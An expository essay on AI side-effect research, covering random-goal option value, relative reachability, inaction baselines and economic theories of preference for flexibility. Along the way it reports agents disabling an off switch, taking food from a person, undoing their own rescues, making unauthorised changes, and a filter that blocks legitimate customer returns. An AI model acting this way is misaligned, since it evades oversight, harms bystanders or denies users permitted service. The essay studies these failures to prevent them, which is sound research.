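# Random auxiliary objectives as a stand-in for unknown future human goals

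## Unknown future goals, option value and reward functions

An AI system that acts on someone's behalf can destroy things that the person will later want. In AI safety research, a side effect is a change to the environment that the system's task did not require. One family of methods for limiting side effects gives the system a second objective, which is to keep the ability to pursue many other goals while it does its task. The designers pick those goals arbitrarily or at random, as stand-ins for wishes that people have not stated or do not have yet. The idea is close to what economists call option value, the value of keeping choices open before knowing what one will want.

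In the usual illustration, Alice tells her household robot to fetch a book from the next room but does not mention the vase standing on the shortest path. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses nearly the same case, in which Alice sends the robot to a purple door and forgets to add that it should not break vases on the way. If the robot is rewarded only for completing the errand, and going around the vase takes a little longer, it will take the shortest path and break the vase.

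If Alice added a penalty for broken vases, the robot could still short out a socket or damage a wall. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that there are so many possible disruptions that it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every one. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimises it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be bad on average, because the present state of the world may already reflect what people prefer.

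Ten years later, systems that complete their tasks well still have this problem. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) added a model of damage to two household simulators and tested GR00T in them without extra training. GR00T is an NVIDIA model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. It opened a door in 92% of runs, but did so without damaging anything in only 32%. With a microwave door, the figures were 92% and 4%. Robots can also cause damage indirectly. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. A robot that moves the lamp can drag the pitcher off the table without touching it.

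Software agents have the same trouble. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports a test of 11 language models on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and tickets. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), the models made changes that the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Many of these were ambiguous requests where the model should have asked first; on the unambiguous tasks the share among successful runs was 4.1%. (The models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 among them, have since had successors.)

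### States, rewards and values

Most of the methods use terms from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect reward through its actions. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do there. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. In the standard model, described for students in MIT's *Markov Decision Processes*, these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

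A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each state, and here each reward function represents one possible goal. In some papers the number also depends on the action. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. For example, $\gamma = 0.9$ can be read as a one-in-ten chance at every step that the process ends.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The optimal value $V^*_R(s)$, sometimes called attainable utility, is the largest expected discounted total of $R$ that any policy can collect from state $s$. The action value $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total when the agent takes action $a$ first and then acts optimally for $R$. Many methods also need a do-nothing action, written $\varnothing$.

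Three states are enough to model Alice's errand. In Hall, the robot is at its starting point and the vase is intact. In Safe, the robot has the book and the vase is intact. In Broken, the robot has the book and the vase is in pieces. From Hall, walking straight always leads to Broken, while walking around leads to Safe with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the robot in Hall. From Safe, the robot can do nothing, or it can knock the vase over and move to Broken, which it cannot leave.

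The book goal gives a reward of 1 for each step in Safe or Broken, and the vase goal gives a reward of 1 for each step in Hall or Safe. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted value of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

| State | $V^*$ for the book goal | $V^*$ for the vase goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Safe | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Broken | 10 | 0 | 5 |

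Walking straight has a $Q^*$ of 9 because the robot gets nothing in Hall and then 10, discounted once. Walking around has a $Q^*$ of $0.9 \times (0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 9) = 8.55$. So a robot with only the book goal breaks the vase to gain 0.45. For the vase goal, walking straight cuts the value from 10 to 1.

### The average over a goal distribution

Now suppose nobody has written down the vase goal. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), posit a true reward function, one that would fully express what people want from the agent, and aim to preserve its optimal value. The proxy puts a goal distribution $F$ in its place, which assigns probabilities to many possible reward functions, and scores each state by

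$$\text{score}_F(s) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim F}\left[V^*_R(s)\right].$$

The score of $s$ is found by drawing many goals from $F$, working out the most the agent could get for each one starting from $s$, and averaging the results. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls this average optimal value. The last column of the table gives the score when $F$ weights the two goals equally.

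That example makes the result too easy, since $F$ contains the goal at risk. But the ranking stays the same if the goals are random. Let $F$ give every state a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Half of these goals give a higher reward for the broken vase than for the intact one. From Broken, the robot gets the same reward at every step, which averages 0.5 across the goals, so the score is 5. From Safe, it gets the reward of Safe once and then the larger of the two rewards at every later step. The larger of two such draws averages 2/3, so the score is $0.5 + 9 \times 2/3 = 6.5$. Safe scores higher because the robot can move from Safe to Broken but not back.

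The order of operations matters here. The formula takes the best policy separately for each goal, as though the agent learned the goal on arriving in $s$ and before doing anything. If it never learned the goal, every policy would expect 0.5 per step and both states would score 5. The extra 1.5 is therefore the value of finding out in time. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced a closely related quantity into economics in 1974. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information that one gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. (Economists also have theorems about menus, the sets from which a person will choose later.)

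*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) argues that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the correct one, even without any information about it. This is because ordinary damage hampers many goals at once. Spilled paint hampers every goal that needs a clean factory floor, and a wrecked machine hampers production of everything it could have made. The correct goal probably needs some of the same things. The argument assumes that the values of different goals rise and fall together, which the paper then tests in gridworlds.

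But an average only weakly protects any single goal. If the score falls by $\delta$ and no goal's value rises, the value of a goal with weight $p$ can fall by at most $\delta/p$. With a thousand equally weighted goals on the scale above, the robot could reduce the value of one from 10 to 0 and lower the score by only 0.01. Gains on other goals can offset even that drop. For a goal outside $F$, the score gives no bound, and any protection depends on that goal requiring the same things as the drawn goals.

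The obvious alternative is to look for evidence of what Alice wants. Shah and colleagues reason that if she has been living in the room and the vase is still whole, she has probably been taking care not to break it. Their algorithm infers her preferences from the state in which the robot finds the room. In small simulated rooms, the robot using it avoided the vase. It also used up a battery to keep a toy train running, which Alice wanted but the stated reward omitted, whereas a penalty on making states unreachable discouraged use of the battery. But when the robot knew where Alice had started, and the vase stood far from any route she would have taken, the algorithm could infer nothing about the vase and the robot broke it, while the reachability penalty prevented this. A robot that knows nothing about Alice's preferences therefore forgoes side effects she would welcome, but it also protects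 things about which her past behaviour provides no information.

### Four choices behind the formula

Proposals that share this formula can still differ a great deal, first in whose ability $V^*_R(s)$ measures. If the robot locks a cupboard and keeps the key, its own score does not change, because it can open the cupboard whenever a goal requires it. But Alice becomes less able to achieve any goal that needs the cupboard. The early side-effect methods measure the agent's own ability. A designer can instead compute the score with Alice's actions, or with those of a bystander, a person whom the assistant affects but does not serve.

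Papers differ in which goals they include in $F$. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses goals of the form "reach this state", with a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. In *Conservative Agency*, each goal is a list of random numbers. Neither kind of goal looks much like a request a person would make. Krakovna and colleagues defend simple goals by arguing that complicated tasks often break down into them. For example, a robot that has avoided breaking either of two vases can also do a task that needs both.

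The probabilities assigned to the goals can matter as much as the goals themselves. Krakovna and colleagues give every goal state the same probability, so the weighting depends on how finely the designer describes the world. If a description has one state for the intact vase and a thousand for arrangements of its pieces, all of which the robot can reach once the vase is broken, then breaking the vase puts one goal out of reach and brings a thousand others one step closer. With discounting, this can raise the score. Turner and colleagues make the general point about their own measure of power, which adjusts the average optimal value. They point out that a distribution concentrated on a dead end gives that dead end the highest possible power.

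Finally, the designer needs a baseline to compare the result with. The naive choice is the starting state, but Amodei and colleagues warned that this makes an agent resist every change, including changes that other people make. They suggested comparing with what would have happened under a passive policy, but noted that suddenly stopping is not always passive, as when a robot is carrying a heavy box. Without a baseline, the agent has a reason to interfere by stopping events it did not cause. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a person is eating, which will soon make future tasks involving the food impossible, so the agent raises its score by taking the food away. They remedy this by giving the agent no credit for goals that would have become unreachable anyway if it had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing.

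### Goals that are unknown and goals that change

Alice may want the vase intact today but have failed to say so, or she may not care about it until next month, when somebody brings her flowers. *Conservative Agency* models the unstated wish. It assumes that a correct reward function exists and that the designers approach it through a series of corrections, which are futile if the agent has already destroyed what the corrected goal needs. Krakovna and colleagues model the later wish as an unknown second task that begins in whatever state the current task left behind. Tsai and colleagues likewise observe that in real homes, finishing or cancelling a task does not undo what the robot has done.

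The same average can be used in both cases, but it covers a later wish better than a current, unstated one, because it measures preserved ability and reflects little of what people miss in the meantime. If Alice has an unstated wish for quiet and the robot runs a noisy motor all night, she loses a quiet night that no later correction can restore. Yet every state that was reachable before is still reachable in the morning, so the score is as high as ever.

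The case is harder when the person's goals change and the new goals conflict with the old ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant that has kept both kinds of meal available still has to decide which request to obey. The score doesn't help with this choice, because each $V^*_R$ in the average holds one goal fixed from now on.

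The assistant may also influence how preferences change. In another of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy content. Bob initially rates the first exposure at −100, but it changes his tastes, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore show him the content whenever the horizon is longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining the right objective under changing preferences. Each either led to undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings only inaction counted as optimal.

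Random goals avoid one part of this problem. If the designer fixes $F$ before the system acts, the system cannot raise its score by changing what Bob wants, because $F$ does not depend on what he wants. That protection could disappear if the designer instead learns $F$ from human feedback, which Krakovna and colleagues suggest for later work.

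## Economists on the value of a larger set of choices

Economists studied this kind of average long before AI researchers did, in a theory about menus. A person chooses a menu first and an item from it later, as when booking a restaurant months before the dinner. Someone who knew exactly what they would want that night could value each menu by its best dish alone, a value economists call indirect utility. Most people don't know what they will feel like eating, so they would rather book the restaurant with more on offer.

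*On Flexibility of Future Preference* (Koopmans, 1962), published in 1964, was an early attempt to model the value of having more choices. At a meeting of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, Koopmans described a decision maker who accepts less satisfaction now "in order to leave open more doors in the future". Such a person might buy machinery that can make many kinds of goods, even though other machinery would be cheaper for someone who knew what they would make. Koopmans thought the idea mattered for long-range planning, but admitted that the 1962 paper had not got very far with it.

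Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, starts from a person's ranking of menus and asks what follows if the ranking obeys a few axioms. The person can compare any two menus, and the comparisons are transitive. A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. Finally, if an option adds nothing to a menu, it also adds nothing after other options are added to that menu. For example, if lamb adds nothing to a menu that already has fish, it also adds nothing to a menu of fish and salad.

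These axioms allow a menu of fish and lamb to be strictly better than fish alone and also strictly better than lamb alone. A person with one fixed, known taste could never rank menus that way, since the pair would be worth exactly as much as its better member. Kreps proved that, when the number of options is finite, anyone who satisfies the axioms ranks menus as if by the formula

$$V(x) = \sum_{s} \max_{b \in x} U(b,s).$$

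Here $x$ is a menu, $b$ is an item on it, and each $s$ is a taste the person might turn out to have. The formula finds the value of the best item on the menu for each taste and adds up these values. This is the average optimal value from the previous section, with menus instead of states and tastes instead of goals. $U$ already includes the probability of each taste.

Kreps proved that anyone who values flexibility consistently acts as though they had some distribution of goals in mind. He began with the ranking and derived the tastes from it, whereas a robot's designer picks the goals and derives the ranking from them. The theorem therefore doesn't justify scoring a robot's situation by random goals, since it gives no reason to think the distribution is uniform or resembles a list of random numbers.

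### Reading tastes off choices

Many goal distributions fit the same menu choices, so a designer could not use Kreps's theorem to infer a unique distribution from the menus people choose. Someone who pays a little extra for a menu with fish on it may be fairly sure of wanting fish mildly, or may have a small chance of wanting it badly. Halving a taste's probability and doubling its intensity leaves expected utility unchanged.

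The tastes are not unique either. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, consider a person who always prefers the longer of two menus. With three drinks to choose from, both of the following sets of tastes produce that ranking.

| Drink | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Coffee | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
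| Juice | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Under the A tastes, menus with one drink total 4, menus with two total 5, and the full menu totals 6. Under the B tastes, the totals are 3, 5 and 6. Both sets produce the same ranking, with longer menus higher and menus of equal length tied, but they have no taste in common because every A taste includes a tie between two of the drinks and no B taste does.

Dekel and colleagues separate such cases by allowing lotteries on the menu. For example, a menu might offer tea and a coin flip between coffee and juice. Adding a coin flip between tea and coffee is useless under the A tastes, so the total stays at 5. Under the B tastes, the total rises from 4.5 to 5, because a person with taste B2 would get 1.5 from the new coin flip and only 1 from anything else on the menu. So whether a person would pay for the extra coin flip shows which set of tastes they have. More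 generally, if a person will value lotteries by expected utility whatever their future taste, their ranking of menus that include lotteries determines their set of possible tastes.

They also dropped the axiom that a larger menu is never worse. People sometimes want fewer options, for example because they expect to be tempted, as Alice did when she asked her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. In one version of their model, the value of a menu can fall when it serves certain future tastes better, and we can infer those tastes from the person's choices. A score that averages over random goals can't represent this, because serving any of those goals better raises the average.

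Even with lotteries, the probabilities of future tastes are hard to determine. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, observes that existing models could not separate a person's tastes from their beliefs about how likely those tastes are, and tries to recover the beliefs from how menu choices change with information. People may also overlook a taste they will later have. Their menu choices would then not reveal it, which is a problem if the aim is to protect goals that nobody has thought of yet.

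### Counting the options

If people's possible tastes are so hard to learn, one could try to measure freedom of choice without them. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for doing so, which Gekker and Piggins (2009) put in plain words in *Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse*. First, all menus with only one item offer the same amount of choice. Second, a menu with two items offers more choice than either item alone. Third, adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more choice.

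Together these axioms imply that menus must be ranked by their number of items. Tea alone ties with juice alone, so after adding coffee to both, a menu of tea and coffee ties with one of juice and coffee. Likewise, coffee alone ties with water alone, so after adding juice to both, a menu of juice and coffee ties with one of juice and water. Tea and coffee therefore tie with juice and water, and repeating these steps shows that all menus of the same size tie. By the axiom that two items beat one, tea and coffee beat tea alone. Adding juice to both shows that a menu of three beats a menu of two, and the same argument extends to larger menus. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the resulting rule naive.

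The counting rule does correct something odd about indirect utility. Gekker and Piggins describe someone who likes steak best. By indirect utility, this person should prefer a menu with only steak to a menu of monkfish, lamb, risotto and salad, although the steak menu offers no choice. The counting rule ranks the second menu higher because it has more options.

Amartya Sen objected that measuring freedom by counting options ignores how good the options are. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) adapts his example of three options called great, terrific and wonderful and three called bad, awful and dismal. Everyone prefers each of the first three to each of the last three, but counting ranks the three bad options equal to the three good ones and above any two of the good ones. Sen therefore rejected the axiom that all one-item menus offer equal freedom. He also rejected the axiom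 that a second item always adds freedom, because a dismal option is of no use to someone who already has a great one.

Foster traced the trouble mostly to the first axiom, which treats all single options as interchangeable. Even when the other two axioms are weakened to versions that almost nobody would dispute, the only rankings left are counting the options, counting them up to a fixed cap, and calling all menus equal. Foster argues that counting may be fair if one knows nothing about the options, but a designer usually knows something, for instance that Alice would rather have an intact vase than any arrangement of its pieces. The same objection applies to methods that count the states a robot can still reach.

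Foster instead uses a list of possible tastes without giving them probabilities. He calls one menu at least as free as another if, under every taste on the list, its best item is at least as good as the other's. This handles Sen's example, since adding a bad option to a great one then adds no freedom. But the longer the list, the fewer menus one can compare. When the list contains every conceivable taste, one menu is at least as free as another only if it contains everything on the other, so a robot that has to risk either the vase or the lamp could not use this ranking to choose.

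### Arrow's probabilities

Kenneth Arrow wanted a measure that could compare any two menus. In 1995, as Foster recounts, Arrow proposed giving each possible preference a probability and a utility function, and scoring a menu $A$ by

$$U_p(A) = \sum_j p_j \max_{a \in A} u_j(a).$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability that the person will turn out to have utility function $u_j$. Worthless options add nothing to the value of the set because they aren't the best choice under any preference. An option adds a lot if it would be much better than the alternatives under a likely preference.

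Foster illustrates the measure with Kamala, a fan of Bollywood films who on some nights wants dancing and on others wants fights.

| Film | Value in a dancing mood | Value in a fighting mood |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly dancing | 5 | −5 |
| Some of each | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly fights | −3 | 3 |

If the moods are equally likely, each film alone scores 0. The dancing and fighting films together score 4, because Kamala can pick the one that suits the mood. Adding the mixed film leaves the score at 4, since it is not the best choice in either mood.

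The mixed film matters if Kamala must choose before knowing her mood. Sen used this case to show how the value of a menu depends on when the person chooses. A cautious Kamala who judged each film by its worst outcome would choose the mixed one, whose value is never below 0. Such a safe compromise adds nothing to Arrow's measure, or to the average optimal value, because each is calculated as if Kamala knew her preference before choosing.

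This also assumes that Kamala makes the choice. Foster notes that if a mortal enemy picked the film, an extra option could only hurt her. Gekker and Piggins consider a milder case in which chance picks the dish, with unknown probabilities. Adding an unfamiliar dish to the menu may then leave a person who dislikes uncertainty worse off. These cases matter for a household robot because a score based on what the robot could do measures options from which the robot picks. If it picks badly, giving it more options may be worse for Alice.

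Arrow's measure includes counting the options as a special case. Foster supposes that every possible ranking of the options is equally likely and that an option's utility is the number of options it equals or beats. A longer menu then always scores higher, and menus of the same length always tie. Counting options therefore amounts to assuming that a person's future tastes are as likely to follow any ordering as any other, even one that ranks a dismal option above a wonderful one. Foster calls these assumptions unrealistic. In *Freedom and Social Choice* (2006), Arrow still endorsed the flexibility view only "mildly".

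### When waiting brings information

These models leave out what people usually have to give up to keep their options open. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in the same year, worked out how to include it. They studied development that destroys a natural area when people will later know more about what the area is worth.

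Suppose planners can dam a valley. The dam gives a net benefit of 5 this decade and 5 the next, and nobody can undo it. The wild valley is worth 2 this decade. Next decade it will be worth either 12 or 0, with equal chances, and by then the planners will know which.

If planners ignore what they will learn later, they compare averages. The dam gives 10 in total, while leaving the valley alone for both decades gives $2 + 6 = 8$, so they build. But they could instead wait a decade, then keep the valley if it is worth 12 and build if it is worth 0. That plan gives $2 + (12 + 5)/2 = 10.5$, which is more than building now. The difference between 10.5 and 8 is the quasi-option value, 2.5. The planners only compare expected values, so the quasi-option value does not depend on risk aversion.

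The drawback of building now is that the dam is permanent, so the planners couldn't use what they learn later. If they could remove it at no cost, they would build it at once and reconsider next decade, for a total of $5 + 8.5 = 13.5$.

Under this argument, losing future choices counts against an irreversible act but does not rule it out. If the chance that the valley will be worth 12 were only one in ten, waiting would give 7.7 and the planners should build. The calculation also leaves out any possible use of the valley that no planner has imagined.

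The argument for keeping options open also doesn't always favour caution in the ordinary sense. A government that delays cutting a pollutant may allow permanent damage, but if it buys expensive equipment to cut the pollutant, it can't get the money back. Both choices can limit what it can do later, so it has to compare the two losses of flexibility. A robot whose owner needs help quickly faces the same comparison, since doing nothing may also permanently close off options.

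### A small average loss

Arrow's measure and the average optimal value both depend heavily on the probabilities, and a simple example shows how much can go wrong when these are a poor guess. Suppose a person has eleven options. Under whatever goal they turn out to have, the value of each option is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The chance that all of $n$ such numbers fall below $x$ is $x^n$, so the best of them averages

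$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

With eleven options, the expected value of the best one is 11/12. (Foster's version of counting gives the same figures if one leaves out ties and divides by 12.) Removing one option lowers the expected value to 10/11, a loss of 1/132, or about 0.008. The loss is small because the missing option would have been the best only one time in eleven, and even then the runner-up would have been 1/12 worse on average.

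The result is different if the missing option is a medicine that the person will need with probability 0.9. If they need it, it is worth 1 to them and nothing else on the list is worth more than 0.1. Losing it therefore reduces the value they can expect by at least $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, more than a hundred times the loss calculated with random goals. That calculation is correct for a person who is equally likely to need any option, but this person will probably need the medicine.

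So a small average loss does not limit the loss for any one goal. The previous section gave a bound for goals with a known weight, but here the goals vary continuously and any single one has probability zero, which makes the bound useless. Large losses are possible but very rare. The chance that a random goal loses more than half a point when the option disappears is $(1/2)^{11}/11$, about one in 22,500. A designer who tested the removal on a thousand random goals would have roughly a 4% chance of seeing even one such loss.

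The small average loss also depends on the ten other options having independent values. If they are brands of bottled water that always have the same value as one another, the person effectively has two options, and removing the medicine cuts the expected value of the best option from 2/3 to 1/2. That loss is 22 times larger than with ten independent substitutes, though the list is just as long. For this reason, some economists who followed Pattanaik and Xu proposed measuring how different the options are from one another.

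Arrow's probabilities give the right answer about the medicine if the goals that require it get a weight of 0.9. But somebody has to know that the person is likely to fall ill, and the designer used random goals because nobody had that kind of knowledge.

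## Relative reachability and the future-task reward

A designer who does not know how likely a goal is can still protect it by ensuring that the agent can undo whatever it does. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) based a definition of safety on this idea. Learning algorithms of the time tended to assume that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel pointed out that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them properly, and looked for ways of exploring that leave the agent able to return.

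### What a return trip guarantees

Suppose an agent has moved from state $s$ to state $x$ and can certainly get back to $s$ within $k$ steps. Take any reward function $R$ that is never negative. One thing the agent can do at $x$ is go back and then act optimally for $R$. It collects at least zero on the way, and then $V^*_R(s)$, discounted by at most $k$ steps. The best policy from $x$ does at least as well as this one, so

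$$V^*_R(x) \ge \gamma^k V^*_R(s).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a return trip of three steps, the agent keeps at least 73% of the value of every such goal. If the trip succeeds only with probability $p$, the agent keeps at least a fraction $p\gamma^k$ of that value. This bound doesn't depend on a distribution over goals, so it holds for every such goal rather than only on average, including the one that needed the medicine and goals that nobody has imagined.

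If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the loss for any goal is at most $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$. In the three-step example, that is 2.71, compared with a maximum value of 10. An appendix to *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* proves this bound for gains as well as losses. The percentage bound no longer holds if rewards can be negative, because the agent may receive negative rewards on the way back. The bound on the absolute loss still holds if the highest and lowest rewards differ by at most 1, because adding a constant to every reward shifts all the values equally.

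The guarantee gets weak when the way back is long. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a 50-step trip back, the guaranteed value is about half a percent of the original.

### Tasks that nobody can undo

In the three-state model of Alice's errand, the robot cannot return to Hall once it has the book, whichever way it walked. Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty $\beta$ for every step that leaves the robot unable to get back to Hall, and suppose a robot that does nothing stays in Hall. Walking straight is then worth $9 - 10\beta$. Walking around, retrying until it works, is worth $8.18 - 9.09\beta$. (The value was 8.55 in the first section because the robot could give up and walk straight after one failed attempt.) Doing nothing is worth 0.

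The robot does best by walking straight when $\beta$ is below 0.9 and by staying where it is when $\beta$ is above 0.9. No value of $\beta$ makes it walk around the vase. Safe and Broken bring the same reward and the same penalty, so if the book is worth fetching, the robot has no reason to take the slower route. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot making an omelette. It has to break eggs, and after that, setting the kitchen on fire would not reduce its reversibility reward any further.

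A designer could instead make reversibility a strict rule, but then the robot could not make the omelette. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this in *POLAR*, on language models that handle simulated customer requests. Before a model changes a record, their program looks in a hand-written table for a sequence of actions that would undo the change. It scores the sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step, and blocks the change if the score is below 0.8 or if it finds no sequence.

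In the retail tasks, the filter blocked 150 attempts by gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to return delivered items and 103 attempts to exchange them. The model's average task reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Customers can have good reasons to return things, and Kang and colleagues think that blocking such requests plausibly explains the loss. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks with the filter. But one of these models gained 0.080 with the full table and 0.087 when the researchers cut the table down so that the filter blocked nearly every change. The improvement may therefore have come mostly from blocking actions in general, rather than from the reasoning about reversibility.

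### Counting every state the agent can reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a paper they revised in 2019, asked about every state where earlier methods had asked only about the starting one. They measure how easily an agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$ by

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

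where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get there and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. A state five steps away has reachability $\gamma_r^5$, and a state the agent can never reach has reachability 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$, distance stops mattering and $R$ is the highest probability of ever arriving.

Relative reachability compares the agent's current state $s$ with a baseline state $s'$:

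$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\left(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\, 0\right).$$

Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. The formula takes each state in turn, finds how much harder it is to reach from $s$ than from $s'$, and averages these losses. At every step the agent gets its task reward minus $\beta$ times $d$. (The measure is a special case of a wider penalty that allows any reward functions as goals.)

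With Hall as the baseline in Alice's errand and $\gamma_r = 1$, the robot can reach all three states from Hall, two from Safe and one from Broken. So $d$ is 1/3 in Safe and 2/3 in Broken, which now gives the robot a reason to prefer Safe. Walking straight has value $9 - 6.67\beta$ and walking around has value $8.18 - 3.03\beta$, so walking around is the best plan for any $\beta$ between 0.225 and 2.7. The robot breaks the vase if $\beta$ is below that range and leaves the book where it is if $\beta$ is above it.

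In practice the designer has to search for this range. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna suggested starting with a large $\beta$ and reducing it until the agent starts doing something. She admitted that this was ad hoc and that a designer who lowers $\beta$ in large steps could miss the useful range.

The $\max$ in the formula prevents gains on some goals from hiding losses on others, as they can in a plain average. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a room with two vases, comparing a state where only vase 1 is broken with a baseline where only vase 2 is broken. The agent can reach two states from either, so a simple count would show no difference. Neither would empowerment, a related measure of an agent's control over its future. Relative reachability (with $\gamma_r = 1$) is 1/4, because one of the four possible states, with only vase 2 broken,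 is now out of reach.

However, an agent penalized only for losses can gain abilities without penalty. In one test environment, an off switch would end the run before the agent reached its goal unless the agent disabled it. With a baseline of doing nothing, agents penalized only for lost reachability disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change in reachability, up or down, left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues were wary of penalizing every change, since this also makes it harder for the agent to make improvements that people want.

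### Compared with what

The choice of $s'$ matters as much as the formula. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent resists changes that people make, as Amodei and colleagues warned. In the sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person who will eat it. The agent must reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the sushi. Once the person has eaten, the agent can no longer reach states that contain the sushi, so an agent using relative reachability with the starting-state baseline takes the dish off the belt first.

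Software agents face a similar problem when they undo their work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes by how reversible they are. They also tested undoing an action after someone else had made changes. In one case, an agent creates a database table, another user adds a row, and the agent then deletes the table to undo its action. This returns the database to its original state but also deletes the other user's row. With text files, restoring a saved copy also erased later edits. A procedure that merged the two versions kept edits made to separate paragraphs, but did not proceed where edits overlapped.

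A second option is the inaction baseline, the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. In that world the person eats the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Now suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it falls off the end, and the agent gets a single reward for taking it off. In the inaction world the vase breaks, and other states with a broken vase can be reached quickly from there. An agent that has rescued the vase would need several steps to reach them, so with discounted reachability it keeps receiving a small penalty for the rescue. In the experiments, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

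The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. It avoids offsetting because the agent is penalized for each action only once, and after the agent rescues the vase, the baseline includes the intact vase. However, comparing only the immediate states misses delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, the fall is part of the baseline. The remedy is to simulate doing nothing for many steps, both from the state after the action and from the baseline state, and to compare the two futures.

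Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2020 that even that misses some cases. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation predicts the broken vase, so the agent is penalized when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the vase breaks by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

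Under discounted relative reachability, each baseline fails in a different one of these cases. In the table below, the two belt columns show experimental results, and the door column follows from the argument above.

| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt | Open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes it from the person | Rescues it | Closes it |
| Inaction since the start | Leaves it alone | Rescues it, then puts it back | Closes it |
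| Stepwise inaction | Leaves it alone | Rescues it | Leaves it open |

The revised paper recommended the stepwise baseline. By 2020 Krakovna had changed her mind, because closing the door is a kind of offsetting and the stepwise baseline rules out all offsetting. Her group now preferred the baseline of inaction since the start, and proposed to keep the agent from putting the rescued vase back on the belt by improving the task reward. If the agent earns reward for every step in which the vase is whole, it has no reason to put the vase back. The original reward was poorly designed anyway. Krakovna recalled on AXRP that in the first version of the environment, the agent kept putting the vase on the belt and taking it off again to collect the reward.

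It is less clear that this works for larger tasks. The host, Daniel Filan, raised the case of a system that invents a cure for cancer. People who would have died in the inaction world live on and do things, and the designer would need a task reward that counts all of this as wanted. Krakovna was not sure how to write such a reward. She also noted that an agent that works for years would compare the world with one in which it had never acted, and that this comparison becomes less relevant over time.

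Both inaction baselines also need a sensible definition of "doing nothing", which doesn't always exist. A driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes. Krakovna and colleagues observe that an agent driving there would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the default outcome of crashing is already so bad. Following the road would be a better default, but someone would have to specify a default like this for each task.

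### The future-task reward

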